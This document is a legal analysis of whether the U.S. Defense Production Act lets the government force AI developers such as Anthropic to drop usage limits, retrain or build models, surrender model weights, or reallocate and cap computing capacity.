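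The effect of case-by-case exceptions is less clear. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, Anthropic was willing to consider waiving a limit when the Pentagon called. The government could cite that to show that the limit is negotiable. Anthropic could respond that its regular term bans the use without its consent, and that offering to consider requests doesn't change that term. Having granted an exception would hurt Anthropic's case far more than having offered to consider one.

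The Pentagon buys Claude through partners such as the software company Palantir, which complicates such a demand. A partner with a rated order must pass the rating on to its suppliers. Anthropic could then object that the partner was unwilling to meet Anthropic's terms. The partner would have conflicting obligations under the Pentagon's order and its agreement with Anthropic until Commerce stepped in.

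### "Upon such conditions"

The government could avoid much of this argument by using the allocation power. Section 101 lets the president allocate services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he deems necessary or appropriate for the national defense. If access to Claude is a service, the president could allocate it to the Pentagon on the condition that it may be used for any lawful purpose. He wouldn't need to show that this was the same product on the same terms, because the Act lets him set conditions.

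A developer would argue that these conditions apply only to how the government distributes goods. During the Korean War, the government used its allocation power to ration aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. A condition might have limited what a factory could do with its copper. On this narrower reading, the president may attach limits to the goods he distributes but may not cancel the limits a private seller places on its own service.

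The developer could also argue that the Pentagon already had Claude, so there was nothing to ration. This argument shows how far the order would depart from past practice, but the Act requires a finding of scarcity only for controls on the general civilian market.

### What lawyers concluded

Rozenshtein considers the question of terms contested, but thinks the breadth of the allocation language "arguably tilts in the government's direction". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told him that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Bullock also told the Associated Press that the government might try to overrule a company's refusal.

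Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that the government had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make a company produce something it deemed unsafe. Dodge and Rozenshtein don't necessarily disagree, since an order can fit a statute's words and still have no precedent. It is unclear how much the lack of precedent should matter.

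The lack of precedent for such a demand matters more after a recent Supreme Court decision. The court held that a law allowing the president to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not let him impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion drew on the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect Congress to speak clearly when it grants a vast power. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Roberts saw no exception for national security statutes and treated the lack of precedent as a warning sign. However, he wrote that part of the opinion for only three justices. The government could also argue that compulsion under the Act is unsurprising because the Act exists to direct private industry.

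The September appeals court ruling helps the government. In upholding Anthropic's exclusion, the judges resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe. If judges read the Act the same way, the word "conditions" could be enough to support a demand for access without the usage restrictions. But the appeals court was applying a different law, which covers whom the government may refuse to buy from. Even Thayer, who backs the Pentagon, accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and an order under the Act would take away that choice. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

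The statute's text supports the government's case better under the allocation power than under the priorities power, though the priorities procedure is more familiar. The phrase about assuring priority is a serious obstacle to using a rated order to rewrite the developer's terms. The main obstacle to using allocation is that no president has used it this way, which a judge who cares about precedent could find decisive.

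### Can a company be both indispensable and a risk?

Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. The Northern District of California agreed, and counted Hegseth's talk of using the Act as evidence that the government didn't really believe Anthropic would sabotage its own model. Endrias and Rozenshtein note how quickly the position reversed. Within days of the threat to compel access, Trump said of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it".

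The Act requires only that a contract be necessary or appropriate for the national defense, so the charge overstates the test. The supplier doesn't have to be essential, and the Pentagon could meet the test for a useful product that it could also get elsewhere.

The two positions can also be consistent. The more the military depends on Claude, the more it stands to lose if Anthropic restricts a use at a bad moment. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by removing either the restrictions or Claude, and Hegseth threatened to do one or the other. The appeals court's reasoning fits this account. In April it described the technology as "vital" while leaving the exclusion in force, and in September it accepted that an unreliable supplier can be a risk even without hostile intent.

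The contradiction is real if the alleged risk is sabotage. In a March 2 memorandum, Michael warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party". An official who believed that would have little reason to compel the same company to supply a model for military operations. Trump's statement that the country didn't need the technology would also be awkward for the government if it later tried to use the Act against Anthropic. Officials would have to explain why a contract for that technology was now necessary or appropriate.

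## Demanding a retrained model, a new model or the model weights

Removing a usage restriction from a contract does not change the model. If the model itself refuses a request, the government needs the developer to retrain it. If no existing model can do the task, the government needs the developer to build one. If the government no longer wants to depend on the developer, it needs the model weights.

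The main legal question for all three demands is whether the Act can make a company supply a product it doesn't ordinarily make.

### Products the company doesn't make

Baker found evidence for both answers in government materials. The websites of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and its parent department, Homeland Security, seemed to support the broad view that companies must accept contracts even for unfamiliar products. But Commerce's priorities regulation lets a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed".

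Baker first doubts the broad view because Section 101 lets the president give priority to "performance under contracts or orders", and the word "under" suggests that a contract already exists. The president may then require "acceptance" of "such contracts or orders", which could mean any order the government places, or only a new purchase order under an agreement the company has already signed. Baker thinks the text allows either reading, so if Congress means to cover unfamiliar products, he wants it to say so clearly.

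The government's strongest textual support comes later in the same sentence, where the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the president require acceptance of contracts or orders by "any person he finds to be capable of their performance". Under this wording, a company must be able to do the work but need not have done it before. The Act's definition of the domestic industrial base, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, also includes companies that "would be reasonably expected to provide" materials or services. Congress was therefore thinking about potential suppliers as well as current ones, although section 101 doesn't use the term "domestic industrial base".

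A developer could reply that the Act allows forced acceptance only to assure priority, and that if nobody else has ordered a product, there are no other orders to take priority over. This argument is weaker against a demand for a new product than against new contract terms, because a new product needs the same engineers and chips as the company's other work. Section 101 puts the government's order ahead of "any other contract or order", whatever product the other order is for.

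The agencies' regulations favor the developer, but only because AI falls to Commerce by default. Commerce lets a company refuse a service "not performed", while Agriculture's rule and the Transportation Department's version in the eCFR cover only a service "not capable of being performed". A company that could do the work but never has would therefore have this ground for refusal under Commerce's rule but not under the other two.

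FEMA's priorities regulation has the same wording as Commerce's, which is surprising because FEMA is supposed to take the broad view. The wording is compatible with that view because both agencies reserve the power to direct a company to accept an order it could otherwise refuse. A government lawyer could argue that an agency wouldn't reserve the power to override a refusal to supply unfamiliar products if it thought the Act didn't reach them. But the power covers five grounds for refusal, so it is weak evidence of what either agency thought about this one. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges also no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

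The text gives the government a reasonable case for ordering work close to what a company already does. It gives less support for ordering something completely different, because the word "capable" would then be the only limit on what an official could order a company to make.

### The General Motors ventilator order

The ventilator order that General Motors received in 2020 looks like a precedent for the broad view, because GM makes cars. On March 18, 2020, President Trump found in Executive Order 13909 that ventilators met the Act's test for a scarce and critical material, and he gave the Secretary of Health and Human Services the power to prioritize and allocate them. On March 27, he directed the secretary to use the Act to require GM to accept, perform and prioritize contracts for as many ventilators as the secretary thought appropriate, and the contract followed in April.

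However, GM was already working with Ventec Life Systems, a ventilator maker, to mass-produce Ventec's design. It was also negotiating a contract with the government, and Trump said the emergency was too urgent for the usual back-and-forth. The order cut those negotiations short, but it didn't have to force an unwilling carmaker into the medical device business.

Supporters of the broad view can still point to the directive's wording. The president told the secretary to require acceptance, and the instruction didn't depend on GM's partnership with Ventec. This shows that a president was prepared to claim the power, but not that a court would uphold it, because GM went ahead with the work and no judge had to decide.

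Baker concludes that the government settled such questions case by case during the pandemic. Ford also worked with an established device maker, and Merck produced Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under a license. In each case, a company that knew the product supplied the design, and the manufacturer was willing.

The nearest AI equivalent would be a developer that had already started building a targeting model with a weapons company when it received a rated order. A developer that had deliberately trained its model to refuse such work would be in a very different position from GM, which had no objection to making ventilators.

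### Retraining a model to remove its refusals

A model's refusals come largely from its training. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and developers train it to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a written set of principles. To remove a refusal, engineers can train the model further on examples in which it complies, or return to an earlier version and redo the later stages of training differently.

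The government would rely on the Act's definition of services, which includes any effort needed for the "development" of an industrial resource or a critical technology item. Rozenshtein suggests the government could describe retraining Claude as the development of a critical technology item. That would require the president to designate the technology and would raise the dispute over whether a model counts as "materials". The government could avoid both problems by calling the model an industrial resource, a term that includes services and processes needed for a modern defense industrial base.

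The definition establishes that the Act covers development work as a service, which defense companies sell all the time, but it doesn't establish that a company must do development work it has never offered. The developer would say that a retrained model is a new product, and Rozenshtein thinks that description fits retraining much better than the removal of a contract clause. The commentary on Mondaq goes further and argues that a model without its safety training behaves unpredictably in high-stakes settings.

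Anthropic has a particular difficulty here because it already trains a special version of Claude for national security customers. According to the same commentary, this version, Claude Gov, is fine-tuned for their work and has fewer restrictions than the civilian version. The government could argue that Anthropic already performs the service of adapting Claude to an agency's needs, so Commerce's ground for refusal doesn't apply. Anthropic would answer that offering some adaptations doesn't mean it offers all of them, and that it has never offered to train away the limits it considers essential.

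Claude Gov also weakens the claim that fewer refusals always mean a fundamentally different system. The size of the change matters. If the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wanted Claude to stop refusing questions about outbreaks, retraining might be a modest adjustment of the kind Anthropic already makes. An order to make Claude willing to select and attack targets on its own would require behavior that Anthropic thinks the model can't perform reliably, and training it to comply wouldn't give it that ability.

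The Pentagon might try to get a small change by amending an order the company had already accepted. Under section 700.16 of the priorities regulation, in the Code of Federal Regulations, a "minor variation in size or design" before production starts doesn't turn an amended order into a new one, so the company gets no second chance to reject it. The rule is easier to apply to hardware, such as a radar set that needs a different bracket, than to a model that the developer has already trained.

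The developer could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear authorization from Congress before they accept a vast executive power. A power to redesign any company's product would be vast, and section 101 doesn't mention redesign. The government would reply that one order for one customer's model is much smaller in scope than the tariffs the Supreme Court struck down. Rozenshtein thinks the doctrine becomes a bigger obstacle as a demand moves further from priority access to existing products. That seems right, and it makes retraining harder to defend than a change of terms. But a judge might not see a small adjustment to a model the government already buys as a major question.

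A developer could also argue that forced retraining is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. On this view, a company makes editorial choices when it decides what its model should say and refuse to say, and an order to reverse those choices forces the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, although several justices doubted how broadly the principle applies. The government would respond that it is buying a tool. When a model sorts surveillance records inside a classified network, its output isn't meant for the public, and nobody using it would mistake it for Anthropic's opinion. The developer's claim looks stronger for a chatbot that gives opinions on moral questions than for software that identifies vehicles in photographs. Even for the chatbot, courts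 have no settled rule for deciding whether the model's answers are the company's speech.

### The Apple comparison

In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. The order required Apple to write software that disabled some of the phone's security features. Apple refused, arguing among other things that forcing it to write code was compelled speech. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the question.

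In a separate case in New York, another magistrate judge denied the government's request for Apple's help with a locked phone. Rozenshtein quotes his conclusion that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". A developer facing a retraining order would make much the same complaint. Like Apple, it would have engineers who could do the work but would strongly object to having them do it.

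But the government relied on the All Writs Act in both cases. That law lets courts issue orders they need to carry out powers they already have, but it doesn't itself authorize anyone to make a company produce something. Because Section 101 expressly authorizes compulsion, Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger legal position than the FBI did. He still thinks courts might balk at making a company build something at odds with its own product.

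Apple feared that a tool for opening one iPhone could endanger all the others. A developer would have more trouble arguing that an order to retrain a model harms everyone else, because it could keep the retrained model on a classified network that civilian customers never use. The FBI also needed a judge's order to compel Apple, whereas under the Act an agency issues the order itself and a company that objects has to challenge it in court.

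Baker thinks the Apple litigation may be both a model and a deterrent for disputes over AI. He warns that the government is more likely to overreach in a crisis, and that litigation can expose a company's trade secrets.

### Building a model the company doesn't sell

To demand a model that no developer offers, such as one that can control a swarm of drones without a radio link, the Pentagon would rely on the same definition of services as for retraining. It would also rely on the president's power to require anyone "capable" of performing the contract to accept it.

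The word "capable" creates a bigger problem for ordering a new model than for ordering retraining. A carmaker with a working ventilator design can estimate how many machines it can build by August, but an AI developer often can't know how well a model will perform before training it. An official would therefore have little basis for finding the developer capable of delivering a model with a specified level of reliability. A rated order also needs a delivery date, and the developer might not be able to name one it could meet if the work depends on an unsolved research problem.

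The government could order development work without requiring a particular result. The order might specify six months of work, a fixed amount of computing time and a test of the model at the end. Such an order fits "any effort that is needed for" development quite well, and it removes most of the uncertainty about whether the company is capable of performing it. But the government can't make individual engineers stay, and the company might no longer be capable of performing the order if the people who know how to build the model resigned over it.

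Liability would be another problem. Baker reads section 707 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4557) as protecting companies from damages for broken contracts but not for torts, such as a claim by someone injured when a product fails. He is particularly concerned about cases where a company must supply something it doesn't ordinarily make or something based on new technology. During the pandemic, some companies appear to have delayed making protective equipment until Congress clarified their legal protection. A developer ordered to build its first weapons model would want the same clarity. The Act doesn't provide it, which is some evidence that Congress wasn't thinking of such orders.

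The developer might already have a suitable model that it uses only internally, for example to write code or run experiments. Then nobody would have to build anything, and it would be easy to show that the developer can supply the model. The developer's best defense would be the "own use" ground, which covers things it hasn't sold in the past two years. A model that it finished last month and has never sold would easily meet that test.

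Commerce's version of this ground refers to an "item", while Agriculture's rule in the eCFR refers to an "item or service". The government could argue that Commerce left services out, so the ground doesn't cover access to an internal model over a network. This argument is weak because Commerce's rule also covers items "provided" for the company's own use, a word that suits a service. In any case, the developer could say that access to the model is a service it doesn't perform.

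Once a company sells even a little access, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share it has sold, whichever is greater. Suppose it sold a few partners five units of capacity on a new model when it had 50 units in all, and has since expanded to 100. The 10 percent share it sold now comes to 10 units, which is more than the original five, so it could not refuse a rated order for 10 on this ground. A developer that wants to keep a model out of the government's reach therefore has a reason to avoid paid previews.

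### Handing over the weights

With the weights, the government could run a model on its own computers, remove refusals itself and keep using it even if the developer went out of business or withdrew its service. It would not need the developer's engineers, so the objections about forced work mostly disappear, but those about property become much stronger.

The government could send a rated order for a copy of the weights, or allocate them as "materials", if that term covers weights. An official might try to avoid that question by ordering a server with the model installed and describing the weights as technical information needed to use the server. A judge would probably see that the purpose of the order was to get the weights.

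The definition of a defense contractor weakens the government's case a little more. It refers to someone who contracts to furnish "materials, industrial resources, or a critical technology". If every critical technology counted as materials, Congress wouldn't have needed to list critical technologies separately. But lists in statutes often overlap, so a court might not give this much weight.

Under the priorities regulation, the developer would first argue that it doesn't supply weights. It could also invoke the own-use ground. The government would respond that using the weights to serve paying customers isn't the developer's "own use". The developer's argument is stronger, because equipment used to make a product for sale is still for the seller's own use, as an oven is in a bakery.

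The developer's position is weaker if it has already installed the model on someone else's servers. Such an installation has to include the weights in some form, so the government could argue that the company has filled orders for them. If the contract and the encryption prevented the customer from copying or altering the weights, the developer would answer that the customer bought only the use of an installed model. But a developer that gave the customer a file it could copy and retrain does supply weights, and would have a much harder time refusing to supply them to the Pentagon.

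Publishing the weights of an older model shouldn't much affect whether the government can demand the weights of a newer one. They are different products, and the government can download the published model without an order.

### Purchase, license or seizure

The government could obtain model weights on very different terms. It might buy a copy outright, with the right to alter it and pass it on. It might license a copy to run on certain networks for certain purposes, while the developer keeps all other rights. Or officials might simply take the file.

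Taking the model weights without a contract would be a seizure, which Title I doesn't provide for. Title I works through contracts and allocations, and the Act's power to requisition property has lapsed. It is harder to say whether the government could order an unwilling developer to sell the weights. The government would argue that every compelled contract involves some unwillingness, and that the developer would still have its own copy. A factory owner whose machine was requisitioned under the old power, by contrast, would have lost it.

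That comparison understates what the developer loses. Weights are valuable largely because competitors don't have them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and explained that the right to exclude others is central to that property. A narrow license for a classified network leaves most of that right intact, but an outright sale that lets the government give the weights to other contractors removes most of it and comes close to requisition. Title I gives the government a plausible basis for the license if weights count as materials, but much less support for the outright sale.

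Offering to pay wouldn't solve this problem. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. The majority noted that Congress had passed laws allowing the president to take property under certain conditions, which the government hadn't met. Title II of the Act was one of those laws. A developer could argue that an official who takes weights today is in a weaker legal position than Truman was, because Title II is no longer available even to an official who meets its conditions.

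If a court found authority for the transfer, the Fifth Amendment would require "just compensation" for any property the government took. Courts usually measure this by fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. They look at what the owner has lost, so the developer couldn't charge extra for the model's special usefulness in a war. Baker says that nothing in the Act requires companies to accept contracts below fair market value, but that the rules for setting that value in an emergency are opaque.

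The market value of frontier weights would be hard to establish because developers rarely sell them. Compensation could depend more on the terms of the transfer than on the cost of training. Suppose a developer earns $40 million a year from government customers and $1 billion from everyone else, and its model will stay competitive for two more years. Leaving costs aside, a copy that only the government could use would put at most $80 million of sales at risk. If the government could share the copy with the developer's competitors, as much as a little over $2 billion would be at risk. Officials who want to pay less would have to accept restrictions on their use of the weights.

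## Allocating computing capacity and model access

An allocation directs where a supply goes and, unlike a priority order, does not need a buyer or a contract. Section 101(a)(2) lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for the national defense. He could tell a cloud company to keep part of its capacity free, or to stop using capacity for a certain purpose, before any agency had placed an order.

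If the Commerce Department allocates a cloud company's chips, AI developers that rent them may lose capacity even if they never receive an order or do business with the government.

### When the government may control the civilian market

Under section 101(b), the president can't use either section 101 power "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. He must also find that defense needs can't otherwise be met without disrupting that market enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

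The hardship test protects civilian buyers. Suppose the Pentagon bought so many AI chips under rated orders that hospitals and banks couldn't get any. Controlling the whole market would let the government ration the limited supply. The president would have no basis for finding hardship if the Pentagon could buy what it needed and leave enough for everyone else.

Congress added section 101(b) in 1952. In June 1953, a month before the Korean armistice, it generally ended the use of these powers over the civilian market and kept them only for shortages of this kind, according to the notes in the U.S. Code.

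A president could make the finding for AI chips in very few words, as President Trump did for elemental phosphorus and glyphosate weedkillers on February 18, 2026, six days before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus* (2026), describes the shortage in some detail, including the country's single producer and its imports of over six million kilograms of phosphorus a year. On the hardship test, however, the order only declares that both products meet the criteria in section 101(b).

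The same order directed the Secretary of Agriculture not to endanger the "corporate viability" of any domestic producer. The Act doesn't require that protection, so an AI developer couldn't count on getting it.

### Does the finding cover compute?

AI chips are materials, so the president would need to make the finding required by section 101(b) before controlling their general distribution. That requirement may not apply to rented processing time or access to a model, because section 101(b) refers only to "any material" and these fit more naturally under "services".

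The government has a good argument that services are exempt from the scarcity finding in section 101(b). In 1991, Congress added services to the allocation power but not to section 101(b). In the same law, it rewrote the energy provision in section 101(c) to require a finding before the president controls the distribution of "materials, services, and facilities", which suggests that it left services out of section 101(b) deliberately. On this reading, Commerce could allocate access to AI models nationwide without showing that anything was scarce.

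A developer could answer that the Act defines materials to include services "ancillary to the use" of a material, and that renting a chip by the hour is a way of using it. It could also cite Executive Order 13603, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Civilian personnel*. Once the president approves a finding, the order lets the responsible secretary control the distribution of "any material (including applicable services)". The executive branch has therefore assumed that the finding is relevant to at least some services.

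The government's argument is stronger for model access than for processing time. A finding requirement would do little to protect chip buyers if Commerce could avoid it by allocating hours on the same chips. A model is further removed from the hardware and harder to call ancillary to anything.

This puts developers in an awkward position. A developer would argue that its model weights aren't materials in order to keep the government from obtaining them, but it would want the model to count as a material in order to benefit from section 101(b).

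An order to one company about one data center probably doesn't control the "general distribution" of anything, so the government could issue it without the finding, but a rule for every large cloud company probably would require the finding.

### Commerce's rules and the three kinds of order

Commerce's regulation is stricter than the Act. Under eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, Commerce may allocate only when priority orders can't secure enough supply for national defense, or when they would severely disrupt the normal economy for a long time. It must spread the burden fairly among suppliers and may not make any company give up "a disproportionate share of the civilian market". It also may not ration at the retail level, which seems to rule out limits on individual chatbot subscriptions.

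Before acting, Commerce has to draw up a plan. The plan must give the percentage or quantity for each purpose, the expected start and end dates, and the effect on civilian buyers. Commerce can then use three kinds of order:

- **Set-aside:** The company must reserve capacity for rated orders that the government expects to place. For example, a cloud company might have to keep 5,000 chips free from July to September in case the Pentagon needs them for cyber defense.
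- **Directive:** The company must do something or stop doing it. Commerce might tell a developer to move chips from training a video generator to running a model that looks for intrusions in the power grid.
- **Allotment:** Commerce sets the maximum quantity that may go to a specific use. It might authorize up to 2,000 chips for a contractor's missile simulations.

Commerce can send an order to a named company or publish it in the Federal Register for a whole class, such as every operator of more than 50,000 AI chips. Either way, the order must have specific start and end dates.

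A company that receives an allocation order has to comply. The rules list grounds for rejecting a rated order, but none for rejecting an allocation order. If the company can't comply fully, it must tell Commerce immediately and do as much as it can until Commerce changes or cancels the order.

The company may not charge more for what Commerce allocates or impose terms that differ from those it used before the order. A developer could cite this rule in a dispute over usage restrictions, because its existing terms are the baseline.

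### Precedents, from copper to face masks

The Korean War's Controlled Materials Plan was the largest use of allocation under the Act. It took effect in July 1951 and covered steel, copper and aluminum. The Commerce Department's National Production Authority divided each quarter's expected supply among military and civilian programs. Agencies passed their shares to contractors, who passed parts to subcontractors. Car and appliance manufacturers had to plan production around the metal they could get. The plan ended in mid-1953, when Congress cut back control of the civilian market.

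The Congressional Research Service traces this method to similar programs in the Second World War. The method would suit AI chips quite well because a chip, like a ton of copper, can't be used for two purposes at once.

Allocation then fell out of use for decades, apart from the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from 1951. Airlines commit aircraft that the Pentagon can call on in a crisis, and in return the Pentagon gives them preference for its peacetime business. Cloud companies might accept a similar deal for reserve computing capacity, which would spare the government a dispute over whether it can compel them.

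The Congressional Research Service said in 2023 that no president had used the allocation power since the Cold War, relying on a government report from June 2019. In 2020, FEMA had issued what it called an allocation order.

That order, FEMA's *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources* (2020), took effect on April 7, 2020. It required FEMA's approval to export five kinds of protective equipment: N95 masks, other filtering masks, reusable respirators and their filters, surgical masks, and gloves. Customs officers could hold a shipment while FEMA decided whether to allow the export, return the goods for use in the United States, or buy them under a rated order.

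FEMA exempted U.S. manufacturers that had supplied foreign customers under continuous agreements since at least January 1, as long as 80 percent of their domestic output of each item had stayed in the country over the previous year. It kept the right to waive the exemption. According to *PPE Export Ban Exceptions*, a notice to customers from the freight company ICAT Logistics, officials in practice concentrated on shipments worth at least $2,500 and containing more than 10,000 items.

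The rule was due to expire on August 10, 2020, after four months. FEMA extended it to December 31 with narrower coverage, as Crowell & Moring's *FEMA Extends and Narrows Restrictions on Exports of Certain Scarce PPE* (2020) describes, and later to June 30, 2021. It lasted nearly 15 months, under two presidents.

FEMA's rule helps the government because it treated a ban on sales to certain buyers as an allocation, and because it reserved the goods for American users in general, including hospitals, not just for federal agencies. But the president had already found that the equipment met the test in section 101(b), and FEMA could point to a physical shortage. An official who wanted to allocate access to an AI model might have neither a presidential finding nor a physical shortage to rely on.

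### An invented example: a 100,000-chip cluster

Suppose a developer has a cluster of 100,000 chips. It uses 70,000 to train a new model and rents the other 30,000 to cloud customers. With 70,000 chips, the training run takes 90 days, and 60 days remain.

Commerce now orders a 20 percent set-aside for 90 days. The developer must hold 20,000 chips for rated orders, and it has to decide who gives them up. It still needs 4.2 million chip-days to finish training (70,000 chips times 60 days). If the remaining chips work as efficiently as before, its main choices are:

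| Who gives up the chips | Chips for training | Days left in the run | Chips for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (before the order) | 70,000 | 60 | 30,000 |
| Training only | 50,000 | 84 | 30,000 |
| Customers only | 70,000 | 60 | 10,000 |
| Both, by 20 percent | 56,000 | 75 | 24,000 |

Cloud customers would lose two-thirds of their capacity if the training run were protected. Taking the chips from the training run instead would delay the new model by 24 days, and probably slightly longer, because engineers would have to pause the run and spread the work across fewer chips. Commerce could also decide which to protect by adding a directive.

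The reserved chips earn nothing until an agency orders them. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would bring in $86.4 million over 90 days. If agencies used only 5,000 of them, the developer would lose $64.8 million in possible sales. Commerce's allocation rules don't provide payment for unused capacity, so the developer would have to negotiate or sue for compensation.

The developer would do better to ask Commerce for permission to keep training on the reserved chips until a rated order arrives. A training run can stop and resume from its last saved state, so the government would face only a short delay. Commerce has to explain in every allocation order how that order relates to rated and unrated orders, and it could include the permission in that explanation.

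The developer might also object that the order is unfair. If four competitors had clusters of the same size, Commerce could get 20,000 chips by taking 4 percent of the chips at each of the five companies. It would need a good reason to take them all from one, such as that only this cluster had the security the Pentagon required.

### Reserving a model for the government

An official might want to stop a developer from selling a powerful model to anyone except the government. A broad reading of the Act would allow this, based on the words "to such extent" and the lack of a maximum share. If model access is a service that section 101(b) doesn't cover, the official also wouldn't need to find a shortage.

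Unlike copper, a trained model can be copied, and a company can run as many copies as it has chips for. One customer's use therefore reduces only the computing capacity available to others. If the Pentagon needs more capacity, a set-aside would provide it without shutting out the public. The more likely reason for reserving a model is that others might misuse it, and withholding a dangerous product has little to do with allocating a limited supply.

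Commerce's regulation is another obstacle, because a developer that lost all its civilian customers for a model could fairly argue that it had given up a disproportionate share of the market. The president could delegate the power to a different secretary, as he did in the glyphosate order, but section 101(d) requires every agency with delegated power to issue its own rules.

The government would have a better case for a temporary order in a real shortage. If a wave of cyberattacks pushed demand for a model above the available capacity, Commerce might put hospitals and power companies ahead of other users. That would resemble FEMA's rule, which kept masks for American users while demand exceeded supply.

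### Moving chips from one developer to another

Redirecting a chipmaker's future deliveries is close to what the government did in the Korean War. Commerce could direct a manufacturer to send its next 20,000 chips to a developer working on air defense, even if a rival had ordered them first. Commerce would need a program with a written national defense determination. It would also need the section 101(b) finding if it controlled the market generally rather than redirecting isolated shipments.

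It is less clear whether the power to allocate covers chips that a developer has already installed. An order to ship them to a competitor would take the developer's property, which looks like a use of the lapsed requisition power. An order to run the competitor's defense work on them would let the developer keep the chips and would fit the word "allocate" much better.

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, considers whether the Commerce Department could allocate chips only to companies that met licensing requirements, or order unlicensed companies to put other work ahead of potentially dangerous frontier models. It describes this as an unlikely and "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of Title I.

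Licensing would depend heavily on the phrase "upon such conditions". A condition that a developer use its chips for a defense project helps direct the supply to where the government needs it. But if the government required the developer to pass safety tests before getting any chips, it would be regulating how companies build AI, and a judge might well expect Congress to authorize that more clearly.

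### Stopping or capping a training run

The regulation contains direct language that the government could use to halt a training run. A directive can require a company to "stop or reduce production of an item" or prohibit the use of selected materials, services or facilities. If a trained model counts as an item, Commerce could order the developer in the example to stop producing it. Commerce could also forbid the use of the 70,000 chips for training.

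The purpose could also fit the Act's definition of national defense. The federal committee that coordinates these powers has said, in guidance cited by LawAI, that agencies can use them to protect against terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics. An official who feared that a new model would help people carry out such attacks could argue that stopping the run was a protective measure.

Commerce can't give itself more power than the Act does, however, and the Act's verb is "allocate". Every allocation restricts somebody. Reserving copper for shells, for example, keeps it from carmakers so that shell makers can use it. But if officials idle 70,000 chips because they fear the model, nobody else gets to use them. LawAI notes that agencies used priority orders during the pandemic to increase production, not to prevent it.

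The government would have a stronger case if it had other work for the chips. A directive to move all 70,000 to urgent military simulations would stop the run just as effectively, and it would look like a conventional allocation. The developer would then try to show that the simulations were a pretext. It would have a better argument if most of the chips stayed idle or if Commerce had ignored spare capacity elsewhere.

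In the example, limiting the training run to 50,000 chips would delay the model by only 24 days, because the developer could do the same training over a longer period. To limit the model's capabilities, Commerce would have to cap the total computation used in training, and even then better training methods might offset part of the cap's effect.

An allotment is a poor tool for limiting a commercial training run. The regulation defines an allotment as the maximum quantity "authorized for a specific use to promote the national defense". The phrase most naturally describes a share for defense work, such as steel for tanks, and a commercial training run isn't defense work. The government could argue that the limit itself promotes the national defense, but it could avoid the question by issuing a directive instead.

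Allocation orders must have an end date, which also makes them awkward to use as a permanent safety rule. An agency can renew a temporary order, as FEMA has done, but it would need new reasons each time, and unlike some shortages, fears about what AI might do don't end on a particular date. The Act supports an open-ended halt less than the other uses discussed here.

### Stockpiled chips and the hoarding ban

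Section 102 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4512) forbids anyone to accumulate certain materials beyond the "reasonable demands of business, personal, or home consumption", or for resale above prevailing market prices. The ban covers only materials that the president has designated as scarce, or as likely to become scarce if people stockpile them. The president must publish the designation in the Federal Register.

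A president could designate AI chips under the Act's hoarding provision, since they are materials. The dispute would then be about what counts as a reasonable business demand. Suppose a developer has 40,000 chips in a warehouse because its new data center won't have electricity until spring. It could defend the stock with a construction schedule and a power contract. Its defense would be weak if it had no building planned for the chips, or if internal emails showed that it bought them to keep them from a rival. Chips already running a model would be hard to call hoarded, because they are in use.

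The designation can include conditions on how much stock a business may hold. Commerce might, for example, allow six months' supply, which would avoid disputes over individual stockpiles. The hoarding ban would be hard to apply to a developer that reserves far more cloud capacity than it uses, because section 102 covers materials and doesn't mention services.

Section 102 also doesn't empower the government to decide who receives the surplus, so in 2020 the government used it together with section 101. The Department of Health and Human Services designated 15 categories of medical supplies under section 102 on March 25, and in April FEMA used section 101 to keep some of them in the country.

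## What AI developers had to report under the 2023 executive order

Before officials can allocate chips or order access to a model, they have to find out which companies have them. Section 705 of the Act lets the government require companies to answer its questions. In 2023, President Biden used this power to require frontier AI developers to report what they were training, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found.

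### What section 705 lets the government obtain

The president can use the reporting power "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", in the words of the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It lets him do the following to any person, including a company:

- obtain information
- require reports and the keeping of records
- inspect books, records, premises and property
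- take sworn testimony

The information must be "necessary or appropriate," in the President's discretion, to enforcing or administering the Act. In 2003, Congress added that this includes information for studies of whether U.S. industry can support the national defense. Commerce had been doing such studies long before that. It assessed the AI industry in 1994, as Bullock (2024) notes in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*.

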